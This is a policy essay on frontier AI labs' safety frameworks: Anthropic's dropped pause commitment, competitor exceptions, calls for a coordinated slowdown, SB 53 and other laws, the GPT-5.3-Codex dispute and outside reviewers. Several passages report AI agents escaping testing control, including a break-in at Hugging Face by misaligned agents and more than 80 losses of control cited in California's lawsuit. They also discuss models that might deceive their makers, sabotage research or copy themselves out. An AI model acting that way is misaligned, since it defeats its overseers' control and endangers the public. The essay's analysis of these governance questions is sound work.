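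**Competitors have strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its work until it can. This requirement is hard to trigger because every competitor must qualify. If each of four competitors had an independent 70% chance of clearly qualifying, all four would qualify only 24% of the time (0.7^4).

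If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces an important risk much more than its own does, and it could match that safeguard at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so, but need not delay anything. This promise covers models of any ability, so it will probably apply most often.

None of the three covers a close race in which no lab can show that the risk is contained. That was roughly the situation in November 2026, when Anthropic told regulators that it had met the automated-research threshold and its main competitors were only weeks behind.

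This problem would remain even if every lab adopted Appendix A. Each lab would have to be careful only while the others were, so if none were careful, none would have a duty to change. The appendix could help preserve good practice across the industry, but something else would have to establish it.

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause outside these scenarios. On 2 April the company clarified that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, and said this had already been true in February. Any company may pause its own work, so the clarification did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. It may still help an employee who argues for a pause, because colleagues can't reply that the policy rules one out.

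### How well the collective-action argument holds up

Anthropic argues that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace of development, and also loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The argument is sound but limited. In the worked example of a $3 billion pause, the pause was a net loss for society when competitors restored 80% of the risk it had removed.

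The argument that pausing would let a worse developer take the lead is much stronger against a pause of a year or more, which the old security requirements might have forced, than against one of a few weeks. OpenAI held its largest training run until 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic's models lost ground to OpenAI's in that quarter. Anthropic then delayed its own pre-training run in November without waiting for anyone to join it. Neither company seems to have thought that a delay of a few weeks would let a worse developer take the lead.

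Competitive pressure doesn't explain everything that Anthropic left out. GovAI lists commitments that would have been little burden, such as requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of ability. A company can promise that without falling behind its competitors.

GovAI also objects that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation. In February Anthropic described government action as slow and the political climate as unfavourable. By the autumn its chief executive was publicly pressing for legislation, so Anthropic has partly met this objection.

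Anthropic's experience with its thresholds gives it a better argument. It had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. If a lab paused on evidence like this, it would probably be the only one to do so.

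The old rule may also have discouraged honesty. As GovAI explains, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. The company's November statement to regulators is some evidence that the new policy makes such admissions easier. One reason is that an admission now commits the company to much less.

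### The critics and the defenders

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. thezvi reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the critic evidently had not read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that he had described the conditions but had not promised that they would never change. The distinction is real, but few readers of the original exchange would have drawn it.

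Other critics saw a pattern. Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, he says, employees pointed to the scaling policy instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the labs, had never believed in the policy and asked others to learn from its failure.

These critics argue that people relied on the promise and that Anthropic gained from their reliance. Amodei supports part of this in his November essay, though he was making a different point. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. If he is right, the pause commitment could have helped the company hire for two years and five months before Anthropic withdrew it.

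The researcher known as davidad defended the change, arguing that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, which he no longer thought plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed, and conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would turn out. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the rewrite at first but later came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

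The two sides agree more than they seem to. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for having made the promise. thezvi thinks changing a rule openly is better than breaking it quietly or editing it just before a release. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust the new commitments.

Some of Anthropic's commitments deserve more trust than others. Risk Reports and the roadmap cost the company little compared with a long pause, so it has little reason to abandon them. The two duties to delay in Appendix A would be expensive when they applied, as was the promise that Anthropic withdrew. Outsiders should probably treat those duties as statements of the company's current intentions. thezvi has promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost.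 November's six-week delay is probably too short to settle whether it would.

Anthropic could make its promises more credible by delaying any change that weakens them. It currently has to publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect, so a looser rule can apply on the day the public first sees it. The company could instead promise that a looser rule would take effect no sooner than six months after publication and would not apply to any model already in training. It could still correct mistakes, but could not change a rule for a model that was about to break it.

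### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic drew most of the criticism because it had made the strongest promise, but by April 2025 all three leading labs had written exceptions into their frameworks that allowed them to set aside their commitments.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows weaker safeguards | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
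| What the lab must do in return | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation | Nothing specific | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor |

*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) sums up OpenAI's clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." That paraphrase captures the incentive but leaves out the clause's important conditions.

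Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on some scale and a competitor released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 50. OpenAI could lower its safeguards towards 50 but not below it. If the competitor had the same clause, it could not respond by lowering its own, because OpenAI's would still be more protective. Two labs that follow the clause therefore could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But if a newcomer released a similar model with safeguards that scored 30, both labs could lower theirs towards 30, so the limit would depend on the least careful developer. A capable open-weight model, whose users can remove its safeguards, would probably trigger the clause.

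The condition on overall risk is stricter, at least as written. A popular product with weak safeguards can add a lot of risk even if a similar model is available elsewhere, because many more people know how to use it. OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, though it has to announce the adjustment.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to Anthropic's present policy and came a year earlier. The company described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they do little good unless others adopt them too. It added that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. It did not commit to announcing a decision to do less, so outsiders might never learn of one.

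OpenAI's clause is the best designed of these. Its full requirements stand until the company publicly changes them, and there is no public sign that it has done so. OpenAI has also never had to choose between using this clause and accepting a long delay. The framework rewrite it announced in August may change the clause before it faces that choice.

### The labs' calls for a coordinated slowdown

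If no lab will slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for labs to slow down together, and in 2026 their leaders asked for this. Anthropic raised the idea in June, and Sam Altman did in July. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, along with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

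On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do.

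Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

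Amodei proposed taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His only firm commitment was the evaluators. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination on pace were legally difficult and would need government support, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that President Trump also pushed back against a slowdown.

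On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". By 30 November, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article.

A lab could have made the September call because it wanted a slowdown or because it wanted good publicity, since asking for a rule that binds everyone commits the lab to nothing until the rule exists. The steps companies took on their own are better evidence of their motives. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave evaluators access, although thezvi concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this access was not fully employee-like.

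Anthropic's six-week delay is the most substantial step. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided its next models needed a higher standard of alignment and safety than it could yet meet, and that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research runs continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The delay resembles the 2023 commitment in practice, since Anthropic held back a larger model until its safeguards were adequate, but executives chose both the standard and the date.

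On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans. Labs would prove their safeguards before crossing each new limit. The proposal applies the if-then form of the original frameworks to every lab at once. Amodei asked Congress to let the government block training runs and releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs could afford the rules and start-ups could not.

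Others thought the proposals were too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. He thinks the country should resume research, slowly, only if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

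Amodei still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, but says "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic tied its 2023 promise to published safety procedures, whereas this new one depends on what its leaders believe. thezvi notes that Amodei does not explain how they would find out they were wrong.

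## How laws and outside reviewers hold a lab to its wording

Labs can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, but since 1 January 2026 California has been able to fine a large AI developer that breaks the version in force. Outside reviewers have also begun working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where they can check the companies' conduct against their written commitments. Both developments give labs more reason to keep their commitments, but do little to discourage them from changing the wording.

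### What SB 53 requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, which takes in the leading American labs. Such a company must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it;
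- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model;
- send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its own compliance;
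- give employees a way to report dangers without retaliation.

A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

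No official has to approve the framework. The founder of the Midas Project described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then be honest about it. Suppose a lab's framework promises 30 days of testing before a release. If the lab tests for only ten days, it breaks the law. But if it changes the promise to ten days on Monday, releases the model on Thursday and publishes the change with honest reasons three weeks later, it has probably complied.

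The fine is also small. If two weeks of extra testing would cost a lab $100 million in lost sales (an invented figure), that loss would be 100 times the maximum fine. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues on behalf of the Midas Project that such a penalty does little to deter a company worth $730 billion. The management time and bad publicity from an investigation cost a lab more than the fine, so the law probably deters somewhat more than the fine alone would.

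### The European Union and New York

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to write a safety and security framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and follow it.

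The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Act some other way.

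New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law in most respects but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law could still change before anybody enforces it. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal rules on safety frameworks in their place.

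### OpenAI's second framework

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt that approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law.

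| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks it tracks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The same, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
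| Response at the top cybersecurity level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models in internal use | Security controls and, in some cases, safeguards against misaligned behaviour | Covered "in some cases" |
| If a competitor cuts corners | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No such exception |

The legal document covers much smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and it is stricter in one respect because it lacks the clause about competitors. But only the Preparedness Framework contains the duty to halt development. To enforce that duty under SB 53, a prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that the law also covers the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" would help, but probably not enough to make the case easy.

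Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy is far more detailed but remains voluntary.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model to pass all three of the company's warning tests for High cybersecurity ability. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company was not certain the model had reached High, but treated it as if it had because it could not rule that out.

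OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, including refusal training, conversation monitoring and a vetting programme for security professionals. The dispute concerned the separate danger that the model itself might deceive its makers, sabotage their research or copy itself out of their systems. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity ability.

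The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place. OpenAI's own account largely supports the facts of the complaint. The company was checking its staff's use of the model only afterwards, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report is the document in which OpenAI justifies its protections.

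In its defence, OpenAI said the rule did not apply. In a system card note, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could take it to require the safeguards "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". It wrote that it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

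| Model with High cybersecurity ability, in large-scale internal use | As critics read the rule | As OpenAI reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy ruled out | Safeguards required | Not required |
| Long-range autonomy neither shown nor ruled out | Safeguards required | Depends on the standard of proof |
| Long-range autonomy shown | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that hacks well but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. Some evidence also supported OpenAI's position. Irregular, the firm that later tested Astra, gave the model a set of challenges that required planning an attack in several stages, and the model solved none of them. A spokesperson told Fortune that the Safety Advisory Group had agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

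The weakness in OpenAI's position is that it applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because nobody had shown otherwise. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on stand-ins. Its report described signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard to both abilities, its own reading would probably have required the safeguards.

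Critics also rejected the claim that the wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin thought OpenAI was calling the rule unclear instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also found the language clear. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

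The critics have the better argument about the text, because the rule, as people had understood it, did not include the condition OpenAI relied on, and the company explained the rule's meaning only when it released the model. That does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. Judges in contract disputes often interpret unclear terms against the party that wrote them, but no court has decided whether that principle applies to a framework under SB 53. If it does not, a lab benefits from leaving its rules unclear.

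Bonta's office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. OpenAI promised to state its meaning more explicitly in a later version of the Preparedness Framework.

The case could also discourage caution. OpenAI faced the complaint because it had been cautious about the model's hacking ability. If it had concluded that the evidence fell short of High, the disputed rule would not have come up. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" under that policy to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. A law that fines labs for breaching the duties triggered by a finding of dangerous abilities adds to that pressure, unless it also penalises labs that test too weakly.

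Google also faced a dispute over its evaluations the same month. On 12 February it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about evaluations for the update, Google answered that those of the older model applied, and later added that it had run more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. Outsiders could not check this, and SB 53 does not give them the right to do so.

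### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, Bonta opened a formal investigation and in September served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). That month he also told a conference that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). On 16 November he sued OpenAI's company and the foundation that controls it.

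California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

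The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI counted these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

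OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The company told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The lawsuit cites two laws on its first page, both older and more general than SB 53, and does not depend on SB 53 or on either of OpenAI's frameworks. In the opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to "comply with its own internal policies" without naming them. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence for its claim under that law.

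Bonta had good reasons to choose the older laws. The prototype that carried out most of the July attack was never meant for release, and OpenAI's legal framework covers internally used models only in some cases. A case under SB 53 could have become a dispute over whether a sandbox test counts as internal use, much like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. To win under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show that OpenAI's public assurances misled people, whichever document they came from.

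The size of the penalties depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them (a hypothetical number), each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

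The court order the state is requesting could matter more than the money. If a judge ordered OpenAI not to test models with strong hacking abilities outside a properly isolated environment, the company could not rewrite that rule, and breaking it would be contempt of court. The order would be a judge's rule for when an AI lab may proceed and when it must stop, with no clause about competitors.

A private plaintiff in Hawaii has asked for something similar. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a suit to pause the company's products in the state until OpenAI carries out safety measures it has itself called for, including its earlier promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. The suit faces a harder path than California's because a private person has to show a legal right to enforce a promise that OpenAI did not make to anyone in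 particular.

### Outside reviewers

Courts take years to settle disputes, and SB 53 does not provide for anyone to settle them before a model goes on sale. Reviewers with access to a lab could at least tell the public what happened while the information is still useful.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is that heavily redacted. Anthropic can avoid the review by publishing more of the report, which gives it a useful incentive to do so.

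Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see almost everything in the report, and they judge its reasoning, its conclusions and whether the redactions are reasonable. They must not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic otherwise places no limit on what they publish, including criticism of the company.

Anthropic's outside reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic shares it with them within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the public might not be able to read the review until more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board sees the report, which would make the review much more useful.

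The wording of the first condition may soon matter, because Anthropic said in November that the company had met the threshold but its newest model had not. The duty to seek a review applies when "a model" crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that the duty has not been triggered. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027. An outside review of that report would suggest that Anthropic reads its policy broadly, whereas a heavily redacted report without a review would suggest that it reads the policy narrowly.

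Anthropic's yearly outside review of procedure would probably not settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. This is because the company's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the reviewer would mostly check whether the officer had done so.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, an outside evaluator, now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

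OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Each group works on agreed topics and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

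The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR can only publish its findings, and it was invited by Anthropic. Limiting a review to agreed topics can also leave out important risks. OpenAI's staff did not expect trouble from the test that led to the July break-in, so they might not have listed it. Delays also make findings less useful. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a finding that came out two months late would describe a model the company was about to replace.

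A reviewer embedded at OpenAI could still have changed the February dispute by reporting how widely staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, whether the Safety Advisory Group had discussed long-range autonomy before the launch, and when anyone first noticed that the rule was unclear. Outsiders still don't know any of this. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report questioned the company's finding on the automated-research threshold, which shows that reviewers are willing to disagree in public.

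### Whether legal exposure makes promises vaguer

If a lab can be fined for breaking a precise promise, it has a reason to make a vague one. A precise limit can also embarrass a lab, as xAI's did. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI set its 50% limit on dishonesty, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. At the time, no law required xAI to follow its framework. After January 2026, the same release would have been a straightforward case under SB 53.

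The companies' new legal documents fit the prediction. Anthropic put its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy and its legal duties in a less detailed document, and OpenAI did much the same five months later. All three sentences about outside experts in the Frontier Governance Framework use the word "may", as in "We may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI calls its levels for loss of control "exploratory", except those for self-improvement.

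But labs began loosening their wording before any of these laws took effect, Anthropic in October 2024 and Google DeepMind and OpenAI in early 2025. The companies mainly cited competition and the difficulty of measuring risk, and both reasons have grown stronger since. California's fine is also too small to explain much of the change. If a lab expects to break a precise promise one year in ten, and vague wording cuts its chance of a $1 million fine for doing so from 80% to 10%, the vague wording saves it an average of $70,000 a year. Lawsuits like Bonta's, which can cover any public statement and involve much larger sums, give a lab's lawyers a better reason to remove firm promises from every document, including the voluntary ones.

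Liability can also make companies more candid. Anthropic made its November admission about the automated-research threshold to securities regulators, and investors can sue a company over a misleading omission in such a statement. SB 53 punishes false statements about the present, which pushes companies to disclose, but it also punishes broken promises about the future, which pushes them to promise less. Its overall effect on a framework's wording is therefore uncertain.

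A lab's disclosures can help a state sue it. California drew on OpenAI's published incident reports in its complaint, and it would have had less to work with if the lab had disclosed nothing. The state has tried to limit the advantage of staying silent by also suing over OpenAI's refusal to answer questions.

Gallagher proposes taking the writing of standards away from the companies, as happened in accounting. A nonprofit board writes the rules for American companies' accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks AI is changing too fast for this, and that SB 53 is better because it leaves the details to people who build the technology. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed a middle option in which the government would set the results it wants and license private bodies to work out the methods. The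 labs would choose among those bodies, so the government would need to stop them from picking the most lenient one.
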